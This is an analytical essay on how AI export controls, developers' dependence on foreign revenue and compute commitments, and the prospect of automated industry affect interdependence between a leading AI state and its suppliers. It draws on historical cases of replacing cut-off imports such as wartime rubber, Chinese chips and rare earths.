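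The permission brought Nvidia little revenue, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter to July 2025, and in February 2026 it said it had still earned nothing there from the H200. A foreign government can therefore cut an American company's sales even when Washington wants them to go ahead. But Nvidia's total revenue rose by about 65% in the year to January 2026, to roughly $216 billion, because other buyers wanted more chips than it could make. While demand is that strong, even a powerful company has a weak case when it complains to the White House about losing one country's customers.

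### The export order on Claude Fable 5

The first American attempt to control foreign access to frontier models never took effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. Nvidia called the rule misguided. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It might have done so without lobbying, since it was discarding many of Biden's policies.

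On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Export law also covers foreign nationals inside the United States, so the order applied to them as well as to customers abroad. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

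Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. It described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

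Lutnick ended the licence requirement in a letter dated 30 June, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The public argument was about safeguards, so the reversal is poor evidence that lost sales influence officials. The order itself is better evidence that they may not, because the prospect of lost revenue did not stop the government from cutting off a leading company's customers in every allied country at once. The government was acting on a security concern, not trying to coerce those countries, but it could use the same legal power to coerce them. The order lasted only 18 days, and its cost is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts, which show revenue 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second.

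Anthropic was also in a weak position to complain. In February 2026 the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the defence department had designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company told investors in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Huang, by contrast, could put his case to the president in person. How much lost sales restrain the government therefore depends partly on which company loses them.

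AI companies do not always want foreign sales. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving businesses majority-owned by Chinese companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the decision had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against a wider public purpose. A company like this might support a government that cut off a rival state and object only if that government cut off allies.

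Foreign customers have learned that their access can end overnight. Zhou (2026) notes in *The China Clause* that Anthropic acknowledges similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. A European bank that takes this seriously will keep an alternative ready, perhaps a Chinese model it can run on its own computers. Such backups make American companies' foreign revenue easier to lose and give the companies a stronger reason to oppose further restrictions.

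### Paying for data centres

Foreign sales matter more to a company that has already committed to future spending. By November 2026 Anthropic had agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895 billion, mostly for computing power. Half of this falls due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. When the planned total was $518 billion, about 80% of it was in contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for even if it did not use the capacity (Deutscher, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*). An ordinary software company that loses a third of its customers can rent fewer servers, but Anthropic would still owe most of the money.

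By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year. Its costs other than computing came to about $30.6 billion a year, and its commitments for the next twelve months were $69.8 billion. The example in the table assumes that foreign customers still provide a third of revenue and all of them leave, that the commitments are the whole computing bill, and that other costs stay the same.

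| Yearly position, $ billion | Revenue | Computing bill | Other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers, no growth | 67.8 | 69.8 | 30.6 | −32.6 |
| American customers only, no growth | 45.2 | 69.8 | 30.6 | −55.2 |
| All customers, revenue up by half | 101.7 | 69.8 | 30.6 | +1.3 |
| American customers only, revenue up by half | 67.8 | 69.8 | 30.6 | −32.6 |

A developer growing this fast would roughly break even with its foreign customers but lose about $33 billion a year without them. It would then have to draw on its savings or raise more money just as investors saw its market shrink. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the worst case for about two years and five months. A developer with less cash might have to stop paying for its data centres. The example somewhat overstates the cash drain, because the other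 costs include shares given to staff and charitable contributions that use no cash.

Losing foreign customers would do less harm to an AI company that was short of computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. That is close to the $5.7 billion a quarter that its foreign customers would provide in this example. If those customers left, Anthropic could let some of the rentals lapse or sell the spare capacity to Americans. A developer whose data centres were already partly idle would suffer far more from the loss.

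A fall in Anthropic's foreign sales would also threaten the income of much larger companies, whose shares many American voters hold through their pensions. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion of its commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), and Amazon and Google also own stakes in it. Foreign investors are exposed too. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, jointly led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and Qatar's sovereign fund had invested the year before. If such investors refused to provide more money, they could slow an American developer even if its sales held up, much as investors made the Greenland threat more expensive for Trump.

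### Needing fewer buyers

AI developers sell access to their models because that is currently the most profitable use of most of their computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. That spending also covers research, so the return on serving customers was higher. The company would gain from turning away foreign customers only if its own use of that computing power were worth more than what they pay.

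That could happen if AI research became largely automatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", in which its models would improve their successors, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. On this reading, customers pay for the computers while the company builds something more valuable than their business. Sacra reports some early internal uses, including chip design by a team of 15 and a search of biological data by about 950 Claude agents. Anthropic already limits access to its Mythos models to approved customers, though for safety reasons.

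An AI company that used its models to make other products could still depend on foreign buyers. A developer that stopped selling model access in Germany and sold new drugs to German hospitals instead would still need German customers. It would stop depending on foreign buyers only if it used most of the output itself, for example to design better chips and models, or if the American government bought the output.

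A state could do without foreign customers more easily than a company could, because it can pay for computing power with taxes and use AI in its own factories and armed forces. It would still have to export, borrow or sell assets to pay for imported chips and machines. If automated factories replaced those imports, the United States would depend less on foreign suppliers, and also less on foreign customers because it would have fewer imports to pay for.

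The main reply is that companies will want foreign markets for as long as they compete. Suppose that two developers each earn $45 billion at home and $22 billion abroad. If one leaves the foreign market to concentrate on research and the other takes over its customers, the second has $89 billion to spend, though serving the extra customers would use some of it. To come out ahead, the first would have to gain more from its freed capacity than its rival gained from nearly twice the revenue. Customers do switch developers. For example, Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Foreign demand may also grow if most of AI's value arises abroad, as Forethought expects.

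Competition would stop protecting foreign customers if one developer pulled far ahead, or if the government took control of the laboratories. An order to all American companies to stop foreign sales would have a similar effect, because none of them would lose customers to another American company. The June order applied only to Anthropic, so its American rivals were free to take its business. A general order would mainly benefit Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

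This makes such an order costly for Washington while the best Chinese models are only months behind, because customers who switched might never return. If the American lead widened to several years, foreign customers would have no comparable model to switch to. They might then accept higher prices or political conditions to keep their access, unless they could offer chips or data centres that the United States still needed in return.

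## How long countries have taken to replace foreign supplies

How long foreign chips stay valuable to a leading AI state depends on how long it takes to replace them. No country has used advanced AI to replace imports on a large scale, but several have had to replace a supply that a hostile government cut off. The United States replaced its rubber supply in about two years. China has been trying to replace foreign chips since 2019, and Japan has been trying to replace its rare earth supply since 2010.

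### American rubber, 1942–45

Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. As a result, the United States lost 97% of its rubber supply, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). The country had almost no natural rubber of its own, and its stockpile peaked in April at 634,000 tons, about ten months' use at the 1941 rate.

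Chemists had known how to make synthetic rubber for more than two decades, according to a Library of Congress history, *The Synthetic Rubber Program*. Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights to Germany's Buna process through agreements with IG Farben. On 19 December 1941, after pressure from the Justice Department, all the American patent owners pooled their rights in a government company, *Time* reported.

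The main difficulty was butadiene, which makes up three quarters of this kind of rubber. It had no other commercial use, so hardly anyone had experience of making it. The government built most of the programme around Standard Oil's plan to make it from petroleum, by a process nobody had tried at scale. It later added three plants that made it from alcohol. Those opened in 1943 and soon exceeded their planned capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944. By June 1944 the alcohol plants had made three quarters of the country's butadiene.

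| Year | Synthetic rubber made (tons) | All rubber used in the United States (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Almost none | 781,000 |
| 1942 | 3,700 | 394,000 |
| 1943 | 182,000 | 489,000 |
| 1944 | 670,000 | 711,000 |

The U.S. government spent about $700 million on 51 synthetic rubber plants and about $2 million a day to run them. The rubber sold for 36 cents a pound, compared with a peacetime average of about 10 cents for natural rubber, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*.

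By weight, synthetic rubber had replaced most of the lost supply within about two years. But manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for nearly every product, and some products, such as aeroplane tyres, needed natural rubber alone. In 1944 synthetic rubber piled up unused while natural stocks ran low, and officials later forecast that an invasion of Japan would exhaust the natural stocks in 1946. Until the synthetic rubber factories were ready, the country got by on its stockpile and rationing. Petrol rationing and a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit, both recommended by the Rubber Survey Committee in 1942, were meant to save tyres.

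Field disputes the US synthetic rubber programme's reputation as a miracle. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled an early version in February 1941 to avoid wasting money, and no butadiene plant was under construction when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Field estimates that buying enough natural rubber in advance would have cost about $780 million, roughly a third of what the synthetic programme cost to build and run.

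### Chinese chips since 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips, on its export blacklist. In 2020 it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them, and at the end of 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions. China responded with subsidies, including 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the third round of its national chip fund in 2024.

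Washington has since relaxed some of the restrictions. Pham and Scholten argue that broad controls and inconsistent enforcement are the worst combination, because the controls push China to become self-sufficient while the inconsistency wastes the time they were supposed to provide.

Huawei replaced its phone chips first. In August 2023, three years after losing TSMC as a supplier, it released a phone whose main chip came from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC made the chip with a process comparable to one TSMC had introduced in 2018. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million products with its own processors.

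SMIC has improved the process since then but has not caught up. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports from a teardown of a more recent Huawei phone chip that SMIC was fitting in more transistors but that the chip was still much less efficient than foreign ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next accelerators.

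AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because they are larger. Flaws fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. With D flaws per square millimetre and an area of A, the share of pieces that work is roughly

e^(−DA)

SMIC does not publish its yields. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of SMIC's phone chips, which measure 137 square millimetres, work. At the same flaw rate, only 12% of pieces would work at 800 square millimetres, about the largest size that chipmakers can print. The low yield of large pieces probably explains why Huawei built its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, instead of two of 665 as in the previous model. On Epoch AI's assumption, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

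Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Because each Ascend is also much weaker, Huawei's chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Some Ascend chips still need foreign memory.

| Ascend chips, 2026 | Number | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, but slower than high-bandwidth memory |
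| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign, smuggled |

About two thirds of the chips could therefore use Chinese memory, though most of those would use the slower kind. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative. Huawei built up its stock before the 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

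Huawei has used these chips to build a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw and, from that, how many chips it held. They estimate that its computing capacity equals that of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger.

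Construction did not hold back Huawei's Horinger site. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Nearly all the site's chips are 910Cs, and a teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The site therefore probably runs largely on foreign-made parts, although Huawei plans to fill its next building there with Ascend 950s, whose processors are made by the Chinese company SMIC. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell chips abroad because it had too few, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

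Chinese chips are closer to replacing Nvidia's for running finished models than for training new ones. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. By December 2026, DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training may follow, as the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

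China has made the least progress on EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI expects China to have a usable machine only after 2030. Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking two layers of circuits, but does not plan to do this in its AI chips until 2030. The tools for joining the layers are mostly free of American controls, but some of the leading ones come from the Netherlands and Austria.

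### Rare earths outside China

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with its coastguard ships, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan was then buying about 90% of its rare earths from China. The Japanese government set aside 100 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) for new sources, recycling and ways of using less. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, in return for long-term supply.

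Lynas started its refinery in Malaysia in late 2012, after protests over radioactive waste delayed it. By the early 2020s China's share of Japan's rare earth supply had fallen to about 60%. Japan had reduced its dependence mostly in the light rare earths. It still depended almost entirely on China for dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. Lynas began separating those in Malaysia only in 2025.

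Rare-earth prices collapsed once the crisis passed. Molycorp, which owned the main American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders eased their terms.

The American government tried to prevent a repeat in July 2025, when it made a deal with MP Materials, the mine's new owner. The Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million and guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, well above the market price at the time. MP Materials also agreed to build a second magnet factory, which should bring its magnet-making capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. Even with a guaranteed price and a known process, the factory was expected to take about three years, starting up in 2028.

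### What made replacement quick or slow

Knowing the process helped the United States make rubber quickly, and SMIC could likewise follow TSMC's route to the level TSMC reached in 2018. But Japan's progress on rare earths was slow even though companies had known for decades how to separate them. Few buyers wanted to pay more for supplies from outside China once Chinese exports resumed. Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, face less competition at home because American controls keep out many of their strongest rivals. Chinese customers provided 90.8% of SMIC's record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

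AI could find a process that a country does not know, or choose better between known ones. In 1941 it might have recommended alcohol over petroleum. But it would have done little about Jones's refusal to spend money, which delayed the programme by about a year. A leading AI state would also have to decide to pay for its replacements before it needed them.

Much of what experienced chipmakers know is not written down. The American rubber programme left 8,000 technical reports from which a newcomer could learn, but a company cannot learn to run an EUV machine from patents alone. This is why China wanted former ASML engineers. Huawei's plan to stack circuits also relies on skills that Chinese companies already have from decades of packaging chips for foreign customers. AI could speed up this kind of learning if it could observe production closely, and what it learned in one factory could be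 copied to all the others. At first, though, it would lack the records of failed experiments that ASML and TSMC keep private. The United States would be better placed than China to obtain such knowledge, since both companies operate on its territory.

The number of specialised suppliers also matters. A butadiene plant needed boilers, pumps and valves, which American industry already made, although the rubber programme had to compete for them with other war industries. An EUV machine needs thousands of parts, many of them from companies that have spent years perfecting a single component. If a country must replace 20 of these parts and has a 90% chance of finishing each within three years, its chance of having all 20 by then is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, assuming the projects are independent. If AI raised the chance for each part to 99%, the chance of having them all would be about 82%. AI could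 help a great deal because it could work on many parts at once, whereas a country has a limited number of optical engineers.

Physical tests and plant growth are harder to speed up. Three weeks after Singapore fell, Congress paid for planting guayule, a desert shrub that yields rubber, but the plants take four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of them under before they had produced much. Chips take less time, but Epoch AI still allows five months from starting a memory wafer to having a finished AI chip. At that pace, a factory that needed ten full rounds of changes and tests, one after another, would take more than four years. AI could reduce the number of rounds by planning better experiments and learning from measurements partway through, but each round would still take months.

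AI would therefore save the most time where the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. Suppose that replacing ASML's machines would take ten years, six for research and design and four for construction and testing. If AI made the research and design ten times faster and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 4.6 years. A rubber programme that took two years, nearly all of it spent building plants, would finish only a few months sooner. On these assumptions, the Dutch government would lose more than half of the time its chokepoint now gives it, while a supplier of a simple product whose plants are slow to build would lose much less.

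## How fast automated industry could replace imports

Robots could shorten the building work, which AI research cannot do, because they could build and run factories, including factories that make more robots. If machines did all of this work, physical output might grow many times faster than it ever has, which some researchers call an industrial explosion. A country growing this fast could replace many imports quickly. But models of such growth assume that the country can make every input it needs, while its partners' leverage comes from the inputs it cannot make.

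### An economy that can build its own workers

There is currently little point in building factories much faster than the workforce grows, because there would be no one to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) considers what would happen if AGI could control robots well enough to do the physical work. Factories could then produce robots to staff new factories, and the country could put most of its output into making more of both.

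Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. An economy that puts everything it makes back into production then satisfies

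x = Ax + gBx

In the equation x = Ax + gBx, x lists the yearly output of each industry. A gives the inputs an industry uses up for each unit it makes, including replacements for worn-out equipment. B gives the equipment and buildings it needs for each unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate shared by every industry. All output goes either into making other things (Ax) or into new capacity (gBx). The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g.

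An economy with two industries shows how this works. The quantities are invented, and machines include robots.

| To make one unit a year of | Materials used up | Machines worn out | Machines needed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Machines | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the economy makes 100 units of materials and 200 machines a year. The two industries use up all 20 + 80 = 100 units of materials and wear out 20 + 40 = 60 machines, which leaves 140 machines to add to the 100 + 100 = 200 already in place. That is a growth rate of 70%, which, compounded continuously, doubles output in about a year. If people took half of those 140 machines for their own use, growth would fall to 35% and doubling would take about two years.

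The answer with the American tables is also about a year. The results in the next table come from Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time, plants run as now | Doubling time, plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing cost nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The economy has to build the robots and data centres | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
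| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time because robots would be cheap compared with the labour they replace. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock. With labour valued at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not matter much, but in the detailed results it lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years when plants run day and night. A leader that had to use inferior chips could face such a rise in costs.

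These figures assume no new technology. A later post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers production redesigned for cheap labour, for instance by dropping offices and drivers' cabs and using older methods that need more labour and fewer machines. The doubling time then falls to four to eight months. That estimate assumes that AGI eliminates all the time now spent on regulation.

### The slower start

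No existing economy has the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Machinery is 1.1% of American output and would be 17% in that mix. Binder's second post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present American economy, keeps people's consumption at its current level and calculates the quickest route to the new mix. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Electricity takes longest, because power plants need a great deal of equipment and the economy already uses so much power. Allowing for construction time and realistic saving, electricity output first doubles after about four to five years, and the next doubling takes roughly half as long. Total output also takes several years to double.

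Which industries grow first matters more for replacing imports than how much the whole economy grows. A leading state could be making much of its own ordinary machinery while its total output had hardly grown.

Until it could replace its imports, a leading state would have good reasons to trade. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machine tools, which would be in short supply. In the two-industry example, importing 70 extra machines a year would raise a country's initial growth rate from 70% to 105% a year. The leader could pay for the machines with AI services. If it cut itself off at the start, it would lose the fastest way to build the factories it needs to become independent.

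The leader's partners could grow quickly too. Binder repeats the calculation for other rich countries, using less detailed data, and finds doubling times of 1.1 years for the Netherlands, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany, against 1.3 for the United States. The leader's advantage would come from its AI, and it would lose much of that advantage if it sold its partners the AI that runs the robots.

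### Directed workers and robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them. Davidson and Hadshar think this could double each worker's output, better-run companies could triple output, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again, which they round to a tenfold increase overall. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work and double in number about once a year. In the third, very small machines build things on an atomic scale and might double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies can.

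The one-year estimate is based partly on American manufacturing, which adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, manufacturing would need about two years to reproduce its capital, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this. Their method is much cruder than Binder's but gives a similar estimate.

The tenfold gain from directing people is harder to believe. The best companies are about three times as productive as the average one, but part of that gap comes from their location or pricing, which AI could not copy. Binder counts only about a third of the gap between good and average plants as something AI could close. Even so, a twofold or threefold gain would matter for imports because it requires no robots. The United States could start making more of its own furniture and electronics with the people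 and buildings it already has.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, starts from current robot production. Across humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones, production doubles about every three years on average. Humanoid output doubles every six months, but manufacturers built only about 16,000 in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

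Reducers, which are sets of precision gears, are the part most likely to run short. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer at each major joint trades speed for strength. A humanoid robot needs about six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year. If robot makers got all of them, they could build 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible.

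Binder assumes that one robot working around the clock replaces about four people, so a little over 3 million robots could do the work of America's roughly 13 million manufacturing employees. At today's maximum production rate, factories would need more than six years to build that many, even if every humanoid in the world went to the United States. At the rates that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable for 2030, they would need one or two years. Both estimates leave out robots that help build other robots, which would speed up production once there were enough of them.

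Many of the robots' parts would be foreign. Japanese companies have long led in reducers, and Chinese companies are now undercutting them. China can build a robot factory in six to nine months, while Western countries usually take two years or more, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Robots meant to end American dependence on imports might therefore contain Chinese gears and magnets, which Beijing could withhold as it withheld magnets from carmakers in 2025.

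### One missing import

Von Neumann's theory describes a closed system in which, according to *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), every good must come from at least one process within the system. Binder's main calculation also leaves out foreign trade. The transition model holds net exports at their present level and meets all further growth from domestic production. Neither can represent a product that only foreigners can make. The tables show that American chip plants buy chipmaking machines, but not that the most important kind comes from a single Dutch company.

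The two-industry example can include an import. Suppose the country's chip plants need one imported lithography machine for every 100 machines the country makes in a year, and a tenth of the lithography machines wear out each year. When the country makes 200 machines a year, it has two lithography machines. To keep growing at 70%, it must at first buy an average of 1.6 more a year. If they cost the same as other machines, these purchases are worth only 0.8% of its machine output. The table gives machine output in three cases, ignoring the small exports that pay for the imports.

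| Time | Supplier sells as many as the country wants | Supplier keeps selling 1.6 a year | Supplier stops selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One year | 403 | 333 | 181 |
| Two years | 811 | 454 | 164 |
| Three years | 1,633 | 563 | 148 |

A cut-off turns growth of 70% a year into a decline of about 10%, although the missing input accounts for less than 1% of output. Robots can still make other machines and materials, but the extra machines stand idle for lack of chips. The middle column describes a friendly supplier that cannot expand. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a forum essay, puts ASML's capacity at about 65 EUV machines a year, with a wait of 12 to 18 months for delivery. A leader that wanted to grow fast would therefore have reason to send robots and AI to ASML and its suppliers, which would tie the two economies more closely together.

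The economists Jones and Tonetti describe the general problem as one of weak links. When tasks depend on one another, great progress on some does little good until the rest improve too. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

According to a talk published by the Hoover Institution, losing an input can cause great disruption at first, but the long-run loss is close to the input's own cost. For a leader with automated industry, losing an imported machine would therefore be disastrous until domestic industry could make it, after which the loss would be a modest expense.

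A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that they are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so a country could make up for long delivery times by building more chip plants. But a country that cannot make the equipment for those plants might still face the bottleneck. Binder also assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete.

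A dominant AI state might not need many more chips at first. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight Nvidia chips could do the thinking of about 130 workers. On that estimate, replacing all of America's roughly 160 million workers would take about 10 million chips, less than two years of Nvidia's output at the 2026 rate. A state that had stocked its data centres before a dispute might already own enough chips to run its first generation of automated factories. However, the estimate of how much computing matches a human brain is uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction, and an economy that doubled every year would soon need more chips whatever the true figure.

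Another commenter suggested that plants could expand production of older chips much faster than production of chips that require EUV lithography, which would let growth continue at a higher cost per robot. But the lithography machines for older chips also come almost entirely from ASML and two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, so the leader would still depend on foreign suppliers, though it would have more of them.

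### Experiments, adoption and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examine nine arguments against very fast growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Binder answers several of them. The answers are mostly good reasons to think that fast growth would eventually happen, but some give less reason to think that imports would soon become unnecessary.

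One objection is that physical experiments would hold AI back, as they do in chipmaking. Binder's growth rates do not depend on research, because the model uses only methods that industry already has. But a leader without its own EUV industry lacks the methods for making EUV machines, and more growth will not supply them. Davidson and Hadshar accept that progress on some technologies may not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers will be waiting for laboratories and test equipment. Even if AGI made engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster, specialised suppliers would still limit ASML's output, according to the forum essay on chip manufacturing. Penn, in *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, puts the number of suppliers at about 5,100, for a machine with some 100,000 parts.

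Cheap robot labour could let the leader try many designs at once. If one approach to an EUV light source had a 30% chance of working within three years, five independent approaches would give an 83% chance that at least one did. The extra attempts would make success more predictable without shortening the three years, and that predictability might matter as much as speed to a partner wondering when its leverage will end.

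Slow adoption could also delay the replacement of imports. Binder thinks it would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at worst, which is a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. AI workers would also be easier to adopt than most inventions, since a company could take them on much as it takes on skilled staff. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared so far. But that experience is mostly with software, which needs no new buildings. Even a few years would matter for interdependence, because if adoption took three years longer than expected, the Dutch government could threaten a cut-off for three more years.

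Some work may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This is a good answer about labour, but it does not apply to a missing import, because even a million Americans freed from other jobs could not make a Zeiss mirror.

Regulation could keep robots out of factories for longer than any technical problem. Binder argues that the work would then move elsewhere. If one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would get the profits, and if the United States gave them up, China would end up with a much larger industrial base. This argument is persuasive for the world as a whole, but it means that the new factories might be outside the leading AI state. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility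 that an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. An American government determined to be self-sufficient could exempt new factories from the usual permits, as governments do in wartime. Otherwise, its restrictions might leave the country more dependent on imports than before.

Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, since the input-output tables can only describe what would follow if robots could do the work.

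### Which imports would go first

The leader could most easily replace imports that it buys only because foreign workers are cheaper, and would find it hardest to replace those that depend on knowledge or minerals it lacks.

| Likely order | Imports | What automation would change | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Clothing, furniture, assembled electronics, ordinary machinery | Labour costs, the main reason for importing them | Building or converting factories |
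| Next | Refined gallium and rare earths, magnets, precision gears | The cost of running plants and of mining poorer ores | Opening mines and getting gears accurate to a few micrometres |
| Later | Photoresist, chip packaging, high-bandwidth memory | Engineering time and shortages of technicians | Repeated rounds of production and testing |
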